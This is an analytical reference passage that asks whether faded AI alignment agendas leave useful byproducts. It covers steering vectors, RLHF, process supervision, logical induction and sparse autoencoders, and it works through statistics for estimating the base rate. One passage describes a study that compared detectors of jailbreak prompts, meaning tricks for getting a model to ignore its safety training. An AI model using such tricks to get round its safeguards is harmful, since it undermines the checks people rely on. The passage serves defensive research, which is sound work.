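Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, run the model on "Love" and again on "Hate", record the activations at one layer each time, and subtract the second set from the first to get the vector. They multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations for the user's prompt. With this vector, GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, completed "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, the model mentioned weddings in over 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without it. The gains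 on a test of toxic language were smaller, with the toxicity score falling from 0.134 to 0.112 for one model and from 0.114 to 0.108 for a newer one.

The method does descend from work on shard theory. Turner's team, which called itself a shard theory team, began with a small network that moved a mouse through mazes towards cheese. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), they changed the network's goals as it ran without retraining it. When they subtracted a "cheese vector", for example, the mouse behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Shard theory gave them a reason to expect this. If an agent's situation determines which of its shards are active, then changing the activations, which hold a network's information about its situation, should change the goal it pursues.

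Shard theory may not have been necessary, though. One reader of the team's maze research couldn't see what it had to do with the theory apart from the team's name. Researchers had been doing arithmetic on word representations since 2013, and by 2016 others were adding a "smile vector" to generated faces. Turner's team renamed the method when they wrote up the language-model work as a paper, and the announcement, *ActAdd steering language models without optimization*, describes the old name as more theory-laden.

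Three other groups published similar methods: Subramani et al. (2022), Li et al. (2023) and Zou et al. (2023). The comparison below follows the account by Turner et al.

| Work | Published | How it finds the vector | Relation to the Turner team's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | 2022 | A new computer search for each vector | Earlier, and cited for the term "steering vector" |
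| Turner and colleagues | First results in May 2023, paper in August | Subtraction, with as few as two prompts | – |
| Li and colleagues | 2023 | Dozens of examples, to make answers more truthful | Developed independently |
| Zou and colleagues | 2023 | Several techniques, some using optimisation | Later |

Turner and colleagues say that Li's group developed its method independently, which is credible because they had no incentive to say so about a competing method. They also say that Zou's group came later, but that doesn't show whether Zou's group learned from them or was already working on the same idea.

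Later citations don't separate the contributions either. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) credits Turner's group with "activation engineering" and Zou's with "representation engineering", but treats the terms as two names for one approach. Other papers cite all four groups in a single list. Counting every use of steering as a use of shard theory's byproduct would credit the theory with the work of people who probably never needed it.

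Without shard theory, researchers would still have had a way to steer language models in 2022 and one that took fewer resources in 2023. The theory therefore probably deserves credit for a few months' head start on a very simple version of steering, plus whatever attention Turner's team brought to the subject.

Steering easily passes the strict test of outside use. *Pragmatic interpretability*, a 2025 entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, estimates that 30 to 60 people work full time on applying lightweight tools such as steering to concrete safety problems. Apple's *DSO* calls steering a popular approach and adapts it to reduce bias in models that interpret images. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is working on a version that follows curved paths through a model's activations, which it describes in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*.

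But popularity is weak evidence of usefulness. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that all seven kinds of prompt tested produced vectors that worked on average but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual examples. At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja used trained steering vectors to make one version of Gemini score more than 10% higher on a truthfulness test. On the next version, steering no longer beat good prompts, and they ended the project.

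As with the 2023 cohort, it is still unknown whether shard theory itself has faded. *Exploring shard-like behavior*, a follow-up to the maze work, looks for shard-like structures in neural networks, so at least one later project has tested the theory. But testing a claim about how minds form isn't the same as pursuing the theory's route to safety.

### Human feedback and scalable oversight

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs the second scores highly. People often cite RLHF as the most important result of alignment research because OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

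RLHF came from a larger plan. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest way to align an AI was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to do what they rated highly. He also expected this to run into trouble, because people can't reliably judge the consequences of what a very capable system does. To address this, he proposed iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to answer questions they couldn't answer alone, train a better assistant on the results, and repeat. His colleague Geoffrey Irving preferred debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both plans belong to scalable oversight, the effort to help people supervise systems that outperform them.

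Every version of the plan needed a model that could learn from a limited amount of expensive human judgement. Most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to before 2017 thought this was impractical, and RLHF was meant to prove them wrong. He hoped to have a first prototype of amplification with language models by the end of 2018, but later said this estimate was about 2.5 times too optimistic.

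RLHF was therefore a planned step and passes only the lenient version of the "not the goal" test. More importantly, the agenda it served has not faded. Arb Research lists several papers on debate from 2025, including a new debate procedure by Irving and Jonah Brown-Cohen, and Google DeepMind has a team for "amplified oversight". So RLHF, the field's most famous byproduct, can't be evidence about what faded agendas leave behind, unless a coder had listed amplification as a separate agenda from the start and found that it had faded.

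The basic idea was also older than the agenda. In 2009 Brad Knox and Peter Stone described TAMER, a system in which a person trains an agent by giving it feedback as it acts. In 2011 and 2012 Riad Akrour and colleagues published methods for learning from people's rankings of behaviour. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues cites Akrour's work and follows the same basic approach. Its main advance was scale. Akrour's group had used small problems, whereas the 2017 system used deep neural networks to learn Atari games and simulated robot movements. Irving then led a larger team that applied the method to language models and finished its first project in 2019.

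Post-training teams at most large AI companies still do the kind of work that includes RLHF. Arb Research estimates that these teams have more than 500 people "in some sense". RLHF is clearly used outside alignment research, but people disagree strongly about how much of its effect depended on alignment researchers.

Christiano thought RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later", and that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done it or something equally good. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was unconvinced, partly because Schulman also cared about safety. The commenter said that in the year and a half after GPT-3 came out, no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people. The commenter wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano's circle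 hadn't influenced.

DeepMind trained its chatbot Sparrow with human feedback and announced it in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. Sparrow shows that the method had spread, but it does not show whether anyone would have developed it independently, because Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind by then and co-wrote the Sparrow paper.

Christiano has a good explanation for why other laboratories did not take up RLHF early. His group worked on it before it was commercially important, so other companies had little reason to copy it. They might have developed it quickly once they had models good enough to sell. If so, the right measure of the head start is how long companies would have gone without RLHF once they needed it, which could be much shorter than the five years between the 2017 paper and ChatGPT.

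### When the byproduct may have done harm

All four tests for a byproduct are about where a tool came from and who uses it, so a harmful tool can pass them as easily as a useful one. RLHF is the main example because its critics think it made AI more profitable and sped up the development of systems that nobody yet knows how to align.

The critic who doubted that RLHF was inevitable estimated that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano at first called this unreasonable. The critic turned out to be counting AI investment very broadly, at $200–500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5%. Christiano then said he would probably accept that figure.

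They then estimated how much later advanced AI would arrive if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Christiano said one to four weeks, and the critic said eight to sixteen. By the critic's numbers, RLHF accounts for at least four to eight of those weeks. Christiano's wild guess was that all his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are guesses about something nobody can observe, but they limit the dispute, since neither side claimed a difference of years.

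They disagreed mainly about what OpenAI could have built without RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He attributed its success to a convenient interface and to people not having noticed how good the underlying models already were. The critic thought imitation would have produced a model that was much harder to control.

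Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in early 2023, is weak evidence of what was possible without RLHF. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and called the result economically unviable, but the claim about its training was an outsider's guess. Another commenter pointed out that it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF had not, which suggests that Microsoft had just trained it badly. Even if Microsoft didn't use RLHF, someone else might have built a better product without it.

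The critics also argue that RLHF hides problems by teaching a model to avoid behaviour that looks bad, so people might stop looking for deeper faults. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that companies would otherwise cover up the same problems with cruder fixes. Christiano adds that holding RLHF back would have hidden how capable models were, leading to a more sudden jump in investment later.

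Those who defend RLHF by arguing that others would have invented it anyway can't also claim full credit for its benefits. If alignment researchers developed the method only slightly earlier than others would have, their work did little harm and little good. If they developed it years earlier, they are responsible for both the faster commercial progress and the safer models. Christiano's position is at least consistent, because he claims a modest amount of responsibility for each.

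A count of byproducts should therefore have a separate column for harm, where RLHF would be marked "disputed". A funder whose aim is safety needs this column, though someone who only wants to know whether failed agendas produce anything can ignore it.

### Process supervision and factored cognition

Process supervision means rewarding a model for each correct step in its reasoning. The usual alternative is to reward only a correct final answer, which a model can reach through faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches on school maths problems in 2022. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, for which people labelled about 800,000 steps.

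Some people trace this to Ought, a nonprofit that studied factored cognition. Ought ran experiments in which people tried to solve a hard problem by splitting it into pieces, with each participant seeing only a small part. Ought hoped that AI systems could work the same way, and that people could check every piece even when the whole problem was too hard for them. In 2022, Ought argued publicly that developers should supervise how an AI reaches its answers, not just the answers.

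The timing and wording are consistent with descent from Ought's work, but an obvious alternative is that both laboratories thought of process supervision without hearing of Ought. Teachers have always marked the working in maths problems, and both laboratories had models that reached right answers by bad reasoning. To establish descent, a coder would need to find the laboratories crediting Ought, or people who had worked on both projects. The coding here did not include a search of the papers' citations, so descent is "unknown". Even if the idea did come from Ought, supervising the process was central to Ought's plan, so the case would pass only the lenient version of "not the goal".

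The origin of Elicit, an AI research assistant for searching and summarising scientific papers, isn't in dispute. Ought built it, and it became a separate company in 2023. Many of its users have no interest in factored cognition. It is less famous than process supervision as a byproduct of that agenda, perhaps because it looks like a product and not a discovery. The main doubts are whether the agenda has faded and whether Ought had planned the tool all along.

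People sometimes also link factored cognition to OpenAI's o1. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* makes this connection in an aside, with a question mark after it, and offers no evidence that one led to the other.

Factored cognition and models like o1 both break a hard problem into steps. But in factored cognition, separate workers each see a small piece, which is supposed to make the pieces easy to check. A model like o1 writes one long chain of reasoning in which every step can depend on everything before it. The compilers' own technical label for o1 was "GPT-4-RL-CoT", meaning a language model, reinforcement learning and a written chain of thought. Researchers had sources other than factored cognition for each of these. By 2022, for example, Wei and colleagues at Google had shown that models do much better on many tests when they write out intermediate steps.

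Breaking problems into parts is common in mathematics, programming and management, so a coder who accepted every resemblance of this kind would give factored cognition credit for most AI agents built since 2022. An agenda with a very general idea would always seem to have produced more byproducts than one with a precise idea, whatever its researchers had done. The right code for o1 is "possible, no evidence of descent".

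### Logical induction and MIRI's agent foundations

A logical inductor works like a market in which simple computer programs bet on mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The prices serve as probabilities and improve over time. The prices count as good if no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues published the method in 2016 as part of MIRI's agent foundations research.

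The logical induction story is strong on the points where the other stories are weakest. Its developers were working on the agenda at the time, so it passes the strict test of descent. Philosophers and mathematicians had already studied both probabilities for logical statements and the use of betting to define good predictions, but nobody outside MIRI is known to have combined them into the same result, before or since. Without MIRI, researchers might still not have it.

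The agenda has probably faded too, since the 2024 compilers put it in their graveyard and described MIRI as "a policy org now".

Logical induction was less of a surprise than the usual story implies. Uncertainty about logical facts was one of the main topics in the technical agenda that MIRI published in 2014, and MIRI planned to solve it. Logical induction therefore fails the strict version of the "not the goal" criterion, even though it is a much more striking result than most planned steps.

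Outside use is also hard to establish. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer built on logical induction in a 2023 theory of how agents with limited computing power should make decisions. Demski worked at MIRI, so their work passes the lenient test but not the strict one. It also came out before the 2024 review recorded the agenda's end, so it can't show that use continued afterward.

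### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to represent each of another model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. They hope each feature will correspond to something a person can understand, such as a topic or an intention to deceive, so that they can look for dangerous features directly.

In 2025, people began to talk about SAEs as though the agenda behind them had failed, mainly because Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that March that it was giving basic SAE research a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who wrote the announcement, had tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests from users. They compared SAEs with linear probes, simple classifiers that learn to detect one chosen property from a model's activations.

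They trained each detector on about 4,000 prompts, some with "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. Then they tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Ordinary linear probes did almost perfectly. A detector that used just one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. Detectors that used about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse when they worked from the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests the SAE had lost relevant information.

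Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had first looked promising. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, calls these results substantially more negative than the ones they had posted a few months before. Two people worked on both this paper and the DeepMind study, so the two sources are not fully independent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which appeared at a 2026 conference, used artificial data where the true features were known and reports that three of four leading types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of those features.

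Still, the agenda has not faded, and researchers were testing and improving SAEs in 2026. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "not committing to giving up on SAEs" and might return to them if someone made progress on the main problems. They were also just one team, and the 2024 compilers had estimated that 10 to 50 people worked on SAEs. A coder who recorded the 2025 announcement as the end of the agenda would repeat the mistake of treating the closure of OpenAI's Superalignment team as the end of that team's research.

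SAEs were also the planned method for reaching the agenda's goal, so if the agenda does fade and people keep using them for other jobs, they will be a byproduct only under the lenient rules. Smith and colleagues have already found one such job. SAE features helped them notice that harmful and harmless prompts in their data were formatted differently, which a detector could exploit without learning anything about harm. But they thought they could have found this without SAEs, given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods, so SAEs deserve little counterfactual credit for this use.

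The wider agenda deserves more credit for SAEs themselves. Researchers had used related methods on word representations by 2018 and on language models by 2021. Two groups published influential results with SAEs on language models within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. If one of the groups had not existed, the delay would have been barely noticeable. But both were trying to understand how neural networks work internally for safety reasons. Without that agenda, SAEs for language models might have taken years longer.

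### The case for bringing a tool forward

Defenders of these agendas have a good reply to the argument that somebody else would have made the tool anyway. Almost every invention would have arrived eventually, but people benefit from having it sooner, so an agenda deserves credit for the years it saved.

In the simplest case, a tool is worth the same amount every year, and the agenda's only effect is to make it available *d* years earlier. If the tool is worth *v* a year, the agenda's counterfactual credit is

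*v* × *d*.

Suppose an agenda produces a tool that people use for ten years before something better replaces it. If another group would have made the tool six months later, the agenda gets credit for 5% of the tool's total value. If the delay would have been three years, the share is 30%. Even 5% can be a lot for a method as widely used as RLHF.

The delay can also matter more than this formula suggests, because other research may have to wait for the tool. This was Christiano's main argument for doing RLHF early. Debate and amplification build on RLHF, so every year saved on it could be another year for work on the harder problems.

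In this case, however, much of that time was probably wasted. Christiano says that most follow-up work on RLHF went badly with models the size of GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later ones. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with a fairly small version of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. He considers this the strongest argument that his work had little impact, since researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches that suited smaller models.

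Adding up counterfactual credit across agendas can also give the wrong total. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of a company that neither of its two founders would have started alone. Each founder gets full credit for the company, so the total is twice what it is worth. Simultaneous discovery makes the total too low. If three groups invent steering in the same year, removing any one of them changes little, so each gets almost no credit even if steering is very valuable. A funder who supported all three may have brought steering forward by years, even if supporting only one would have achieved little.

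The delay therefore depends on the story and on what is removed. Without shard theory, steering would probably have arrived months later. Without alignment researchers, RLHF could have arrived anywhere from a few months to several years later, depending on how quickly companies would have responded once they needed it. A long delay is most plausible for logical induction, because nobody else seems to have found it, but it also has the fewest known users, so *v* may be close to zero.

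### How the five stories score

"Strict" and "lenient" mean the same in this table as in the one for the 12 invented agendas. Continued use is marked with a dash if the agenda is still active, because that test applies only after an agenda fades.

RLHF and SAEs are excluded because their agendas are still active. Process supervision and logical induction can't pass the strict rules because they were part of their agendas' plans. Of the five, only steering could still pass, and only if shard theory faded more than two years before outsiders last used steering.

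| Tool and agenda | Has the agenda faded? | Not the goal | Descent | Outside use | Continued use | Independent discovery | Byproduct of a faded agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering, from shard theory | Unknown | strict | strict | strict | unknown | Yes, in the same year | Lenient: yes, if the agenda has faded. Strict: unknown |
| RLHF, from scalable oversight | No | lenient | strict | strict | – | Earlier versions on small problems; later discovery disputed | No |
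| Process supervision, from factored cognition | Unknown | lenient | unknown | strict | unknown | Plausible | Lenient: unknown. Strict: no |
| Logical induction, from agent foundations | Probably | lenient | strict | lenient | unknown | None known | Lenient: unknown. Strict: no |
| SAEs, from interpretability | No | lenient | strict | strict | – | Two groups at once, both within the agenda | No |

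## Turning the counts into a base rate

Suppose a forward count follows 20 faded agendas. Three left a byproduct, searches found none for 11, and the other six are unknown because too few records survive. Reporting a rate of 3 in 20, or 15%, would assume that none of the six unknown agendas left a byproduct. Real counts have the same kind of gaps, but we can still calculate the range of rates they allow.

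### Bounds from the unknown cases

The safest first step is to bound the rate without guessing about the six unknown agendas. If none of them left a byproduct, the rate is 3 in 20, or 15%. If all of them did, it is 9 in 20, or 45%. As long as the coder got the other 14 right, the rate for these 20 agendas is between those bounds.

Dropping the unknown agendas gives 3 in 14, or 21%, but this assumes that agendas with poor records left byproducts as often as the rest. They probably left fewer, since outside users of a byproduct create records. If they were half as likely to leave one, the expected total is about 3.6 in 20, or 18%. Counting them all as failures is too pessimistic. Almost a third of the TESS survey experiments that nobody wrote up, for example, had strong or mixed results.

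Sometimes the coder knows what an agenda produced but not whether it has faded, so the denominator is uncertain too. Suppose 14 agendas have definitely faded and 3 of them left a byproduct. Another six may have faded, and two of those have produced something that would count. The rate is lowest, at 3 in 18 (17%), if only the four unproductive ones have faded, and highest, at 5 in 16 (31%), if only the two productive ones have. Most of the uncertainty in the 2023 theory cohort comes from not knowing whether an agenda has faded.

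### Allowing for chance

The bounds apply only to the agendas on the list. A forecast for similar agendas also has to allow for luck, because another 20 of the same kind might have produced two byproducts or five.

One way to do this is to try every possible rate and see how well it explains the count. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that exactly 3 of 20 agendas leave a byproduct is

1,140 × *p*³ × (1 − *p*)¹⁷,

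where 1,140 is the number of ways to choose 3 agendas from 20. The result is 24% when *p* is 15%, 6% when *p* is 5%, and only 0.1% when *p* is 50%. So a true rate of 50% is very hard to square with the count, while 5% is unlikely but possible.

Plotting this chance for every *p* from 0 to 1 gives a curve with a single hump. Rescaled so that the area under it is 1, the curve is a Beta distribution. Cutting off 2.5% of the area at each end leaves a 95% interval, here from 5% to 36%. If every rate seemed equally plausible before the count, there is now a 95% chance that the true rate is in that interval.

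Treating every rate as equally plausible at the start has the same effect as adding two imaginary agendas, one that left a byproduct and one that didn't. The average of the curve is therefore 4 in 22, or 18%, rather than 3 in 20, or 15%. The two imaginary agendas matter little beside 20 real ones, but they can dominate a very small count.

The interval of 5% to 36% assumes that all six unknown agendas left nothing. If all six left a byproduct, the count is 9 in 20 and the interval is 26% to 66%. A cautious analyst would report the whole span, from 5% to 66%, to allow for both the small sample and the unknown outcomes.

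A longer list narrows this span only partly if the share of unknown cases stays the same. With 200 agendas, 30 byproducts and 60 unknown cases, the bounds are still 15% and 45%, and the full span is 11% to 52%. If the coder instead keeps the original 20 agendas, settles all six unknown cases and finds one more byproduct, the interval for 4 in 20 is 8% to 42%, which is narrower. Emailing the researchers behind the six unknown cases can therefore narrow the range more than adding 180 agendas.

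When a count finds no byproducts at all, there is a shortcut. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that none of *n* agendas leaves a byproduct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing this result is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. This is a 95% upper bound. Finding nothing in 100 agendas means the rate is probably below 3%. For 20 agendas the shortcut gives 15% and the exact formula 14%, so even 20 failures in a row are compatible with about one agenda in seven leaving a byproduct. The shortcut breaks down for very small counts. For a single agenda it gives 300%, while the exact bound is 95%. The Beta method gives somewhat lower bounds than the exact formula, because its imaginary failure counts as one more agenda that left nothing.

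### A forward count from medicine

Medical researchers have done a similar count on a larger scale. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) identified the 101 articles in six major basic science journals from 1979 to 1983 that clearly stated that the technology had new promise for treating or preventing disease. They followed each one to October 2002.

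| Outcome by October 2002 | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one published trial with favourable results | 19 | 19% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% |
| In extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 | 1% |

With 101 cases, chance matters much less. The 95% interval for the licensing rate is about 2% to 11%. The definition of success matters more, since 27% of the same findings reached a randomised trial and 1% came into extensive use.

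The overall rate also hides a large difference within the group. When an author of the original article worked in industry, clinical testing came about eight times as fast (95% interval 3 to 19). According to *Materializing research promises* (Ioannidis, 2004), this suggests that companies mostly develop research they were involved in from the start and seldom pick up what others developed independently. Alignment might have a similar split between agendas inside AI companies and those of independent researchers. If so, a single base rate would be too low for one group and too high for the other.

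The medical rates can't be used for alignment byproducts, mainly because Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues asked whether a finding had achieved what its authors promised. A proposed drug that failed but left a laboratory technique that everyone adopted would be a failure in the medical count but a success in a count of byproducts.

The medical researchers also counted individual findings, whether or not anyone was still pursuing them, while a single faded agenda may have produced dozens of findings. All 101 findings had appeared in leading journals, which many alignment agendas never do, so the medical rate might be too high as a guide to alignment. But it might be too low because a treatment has to pass expensive trials before it can be licensed, while anyone can download a software library in a minute. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the medical rate isn't a safe upper or lower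 limit.

### Correcting a list made from memory

A forward count isn't always possible. For agendas that faded before anyone made good lists, the only evidence may be what people remember. A list from memory can still give a rate if the analyst can estimate how much more likely people are to remember a failed agenda that produced a useful byproduct than one that didn't.

Let *p* be the true share of faded agendas that left a byproduct, and *s* the share on the remembered list. Suppose people remember a fraction *m* of the agendas that left nothing, and are *k* times as likely to remember an agenda that left a byproduct. For every agenda that faded, the list will contain *pkm* agendas with a byproduct and (1 − *p*)*m* without one, so

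*s* = *pkm* / (*pkm* + (1 − *p*)*m*) = *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

The fraction *m* cancels out, which is why general forgetting does no harm. Rearranging to find *p* gives

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

In the earlier example of a hundred faded agendas, *k* was 9, so the formula converts the remembered rate of 50% to the true rate of 10%.

| *k* | True rate if the list shows 20% | True rate if the list shows 50% | True rate if the list shows 80% |
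|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 89% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 8% | 25% | 57% |
| 5 | 5% | 17% | 44% |
| 9 | 3% | 10% | 31% |
| 20 | 1% | 5% | 17% |

The first row describes a field where people remember the failures better than the tools. Alignment has a few famous failures, but *k* is probably above 1 for the field as a whole.

The formula can't correct a list of famous stories made by tracing well-known tools back to their agendas. Every agenda on such a list left a byproduct, so *s* is 100% and the formula gives a true rate of 100% whatever the value of *k*. The correction works only if the list includes some agendas that left nothing.

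Measuring *k* is hard because it requires knowing which agendas people have forgotten. A researcher could ask colleagues to name faded agendas from memory, then compare their answers with a forward count. Suppose the forward count has 4 agendas with a byproduct and 16 without, and the colleagues name 3 of those with a byproduct and 4 of those without. Then *k* is 75% divided by 25%, or 3. If they had named one fewer agenda with a byproduct, *k* would be 2. If they had named two fewer without, it would be 6. For a list in which 50% of agendas had a byproduct, the true rate would be 33% if *k* is 2 and 14% if *k* is 6.

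This is also somewhat circular, because anyone who has a forward count already knows the rate for those agendas and doesn't need *k*. The estimate is useful only for agendas outside the count, such as those that faded before 2018, and people have had longer to forget those. The estimate also depends on who answers, since someone who was at MIRI in 2018 will remember different failures than an engineer who learned about shard theory through steering.

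Biomedicine gives some reason to expect a high *k*. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes research areas that outsiders have stopped following. Early refutations of a new claim attract attention, but few people bother to refute an area that others have already left, so it may fossilise, with its own meetings and journals. Negative results from trials also tend to appear later than positive ones. If reports of failed alignment agendas also appear late, *k* will be highest in the first years after the agendas end, when most people would do a count.

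A careful list can have its own *k*, so the correction for one list shouldn't be applied to another. The 2023 index predates most of the outcomes, so its *k* should be close to 1, although activation steering was already well known when the compilers listed shard theory. Discounting a good forward count for biased memory would correct an error the count had already avoided.

### Byproducts that arrive late

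A count can also stop too soon. If only half of all eventual byproducts appear within two years, a two-year count will give half the true rate. To correct for this, the analyst should divide the observed rate by the share of byproducts that have had time to appear. If the search misses some existing byproducts, dividing by the share it finds corrects for that too.

Nobody has measured that share for alignment. In medicine, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that if 10 to 12 years passed without a published study in people, one seldom followed, so their follow-up of about two decades probably caught most of the human testing that would ever happen. Software can spread much faster than a medical treatment, but the evidence on the 2023 theory cohort covers only two years.

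When agendas faded at different times, the coder can use the older ones to estimate what to expect from the newer ones. Suppose 20 agendas have faded and two of them (10%) have a qualifying byproduct within two years. Of the other 18, eight faded only two years ago, so nothing more is known about them. The coder can follow the remaining ten for another four years, and one of them (10%) gains a byproduct in that time. The simple rate is 3 in 20, or 15%. But the chance of getting through both periods without a byproduct is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the estimated rate after six years is 19%.

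Medical statisticians use this approach, known as the Kaplan–Meier method, when patients join a study at different times. It assumes that newer cases will behave like older ones. That's doubtful for alignment, because the field has changed quickly. A tool from 2018 had far fewer potential users than one from 2025.

A count taken while some agendas are still live may also give too low a rate, even if the coder has found every byproduct so far. The first agendas in a cohort to fade may be the small ones that produced little, while those that last ten years have more time to produce byproducts. The coder should therefore repeat the count on the same list as more of its agendas end.

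### Agendas that share people

The Beta interval treats each agenda as an independent trial, but alignment agendas often share researchers or funders. The 2023 index listed the researcher davidad under both Open Agency Architecture and boundaries. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed Caspar Oesterheld and the funder Polaris Ventures under both the Center on Long-Term Risk and FOCAL. Two agendas may fade together if a shared funder pulls out, and both may leave tools behind if a shared researcher is good at building them.

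A standard adjustment replaces the number of agendas with a smaller effective number. If *n* agendas come in groups of *g*, the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*g* − 1)*r*).

*r* measures how similar the outcomes within a group are. It is 0 if agendas in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. Twenty agendas in five groups of four, with *r* at one third, give as much information as 10 independent ones. The best estimate doesn't change, but the interval becomes about 40% wider. If *r* were 1, the twenty would count as five independent agendas.

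Overlap also makes it harder to decide which agenda a result belongs to. In a comment on *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the 2023 index, a former member of the sharp-left-turn group discussed research on "catastrophic Goodhart", where optimising an imperfect measure of what people want stops giving them any of it. The commenter said a subproblem the group ran into had inspired the research, but that the research belonged to the effort to understand optimisation, not to the group's own project. The commenter had cut back on paid hours at MIRI to do it, and the Long-Term Future Fund funded it several months later.

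This work passes the lenient test of descent because its maker credits the sharp-left-turn project as a source. It fails the strict test if, as the commenter believed, it was not part of that project. The 2023 and 2024 reviews list the work but don't show any outside use, so the group is still coded "nothing found". Under the lenient rules, a single outside user could change that. If the coder credited both agendas with the same result and both had faded, one piece of research would count as two successes.

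### Weighting by staff or money

Counting each agenda once gives a one-person project the same weight as an eleven-person company. That suits someone about to start an agenda who wants to know how such attempts usually turn out. A funder may care more about what share of the money went to agendas that left something useful, and a researcher looking for a job may care about what share of the people worked on them.

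Whether we count agendas or staff matters even in the small theory cohort. The sharp-left-turn group and the six agendas of unknown status had about 24 staff between them in 2023. If all seven have faded and steering counts as shard theory's byproduct, the rate is 1 in 7 (14%) by agenda and 4 in 24 (17%) by staff. But 11 of the 24 people worked on cognitive emulation at Conjecture. If that work continues privately, it drops out of the count, and the rate rises to 4 in 13 (31%) by staff but only to 1 in 6 (17%) by agenda. If it has faded and left a byproduct that nobody has found, the rate by staff is 15 in 24 (63%).

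Weighting by staff makes the result depend heavily on one company. The effective number of agendas is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For staff of 2, 11, 3, 4, 1, 2 and 1, that is 576/156, or 3.7, so the seven agendas weighted this way contain about as much information as four weighted equally.

Money is a worse weight, because the figures are incomplete and cover different periods. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* reports at least $581,458 for shard theory's successors in 2023–24. The 2023 index gives about $900,000 in total for the other five agendas apart from cognitive emulation, if boundaries received the index's upper limit of $100,000. For cognitive emulation, it gives only "millions". Shard theory's share of the money would be about 17% if that meant $2 million, and 5% if it meant $10 million. A rate weighted by money would therefore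 depend mostly on the coder's guess about cognitive emulation's funding.

Larger agendas also have more people to make tools and more contacts who might use them, so a higher rate by staff or money wouldn't show that large agendas are a better investment. The coder would have to compare byproducts per person or per dollar, but the yes-or-no codes don't record how many byproducts each agenda left.

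### The range for the 2023 theory agendas

The ranges below are original to this reference. They use the theory cohort as coded earlier, with one faded agenda, six of unknown status and 11 still live. Activation steering is the only candidate byproduct. It counts under the lenient rules if shard theory has faded, and under the strict rules only if shard theory faded early enough. Where a count is zero, the range starts at 0% and the whole 5% it excludes is at the top.

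| Agendas that have faded | Lenient count | Lenient 95% range | Strict count | Strict 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp-left-turn group only | 0 in 1 | 0–78% | 0 in 1 | 0–78% |
| That group and shard theory | 1 in 2 | 9–91% | 0 or 1 in 2 | 0–91% |
| All seven except shard theory | 0 in 6 | 0–35% | 0 in 6 | 0–35% |
| All seven | 1 in 7 | 3–53% | 0 or 1 in 7 | 0–53% |

Across all rows, the lenient and strict ranges both run from 0% to 91%, so the data rule out only the claim that almost every faded agenda leaves a byproduct. Even that depends partly on the two imaginary agendas that the Beta method adds. A method without them puts the upper limit for 1 in 2 at 99%. If someone outside had used the catastrophic Goodhart work, the second row's lenient count would be 2 in 2, and the data would no longer rule out a rate of 100%.

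The last row gives the most usable range because it has the most agendas. It puts the lenient rate between 3% and 53%, and the strict rate between 0% and 53%. If shard theory faded too late for steering to pass the strict tests, the strict count is 0 in 7 and the upper limit falls to 31%. All these figures assume that the six unknown agendas have ended, which nobody has established.

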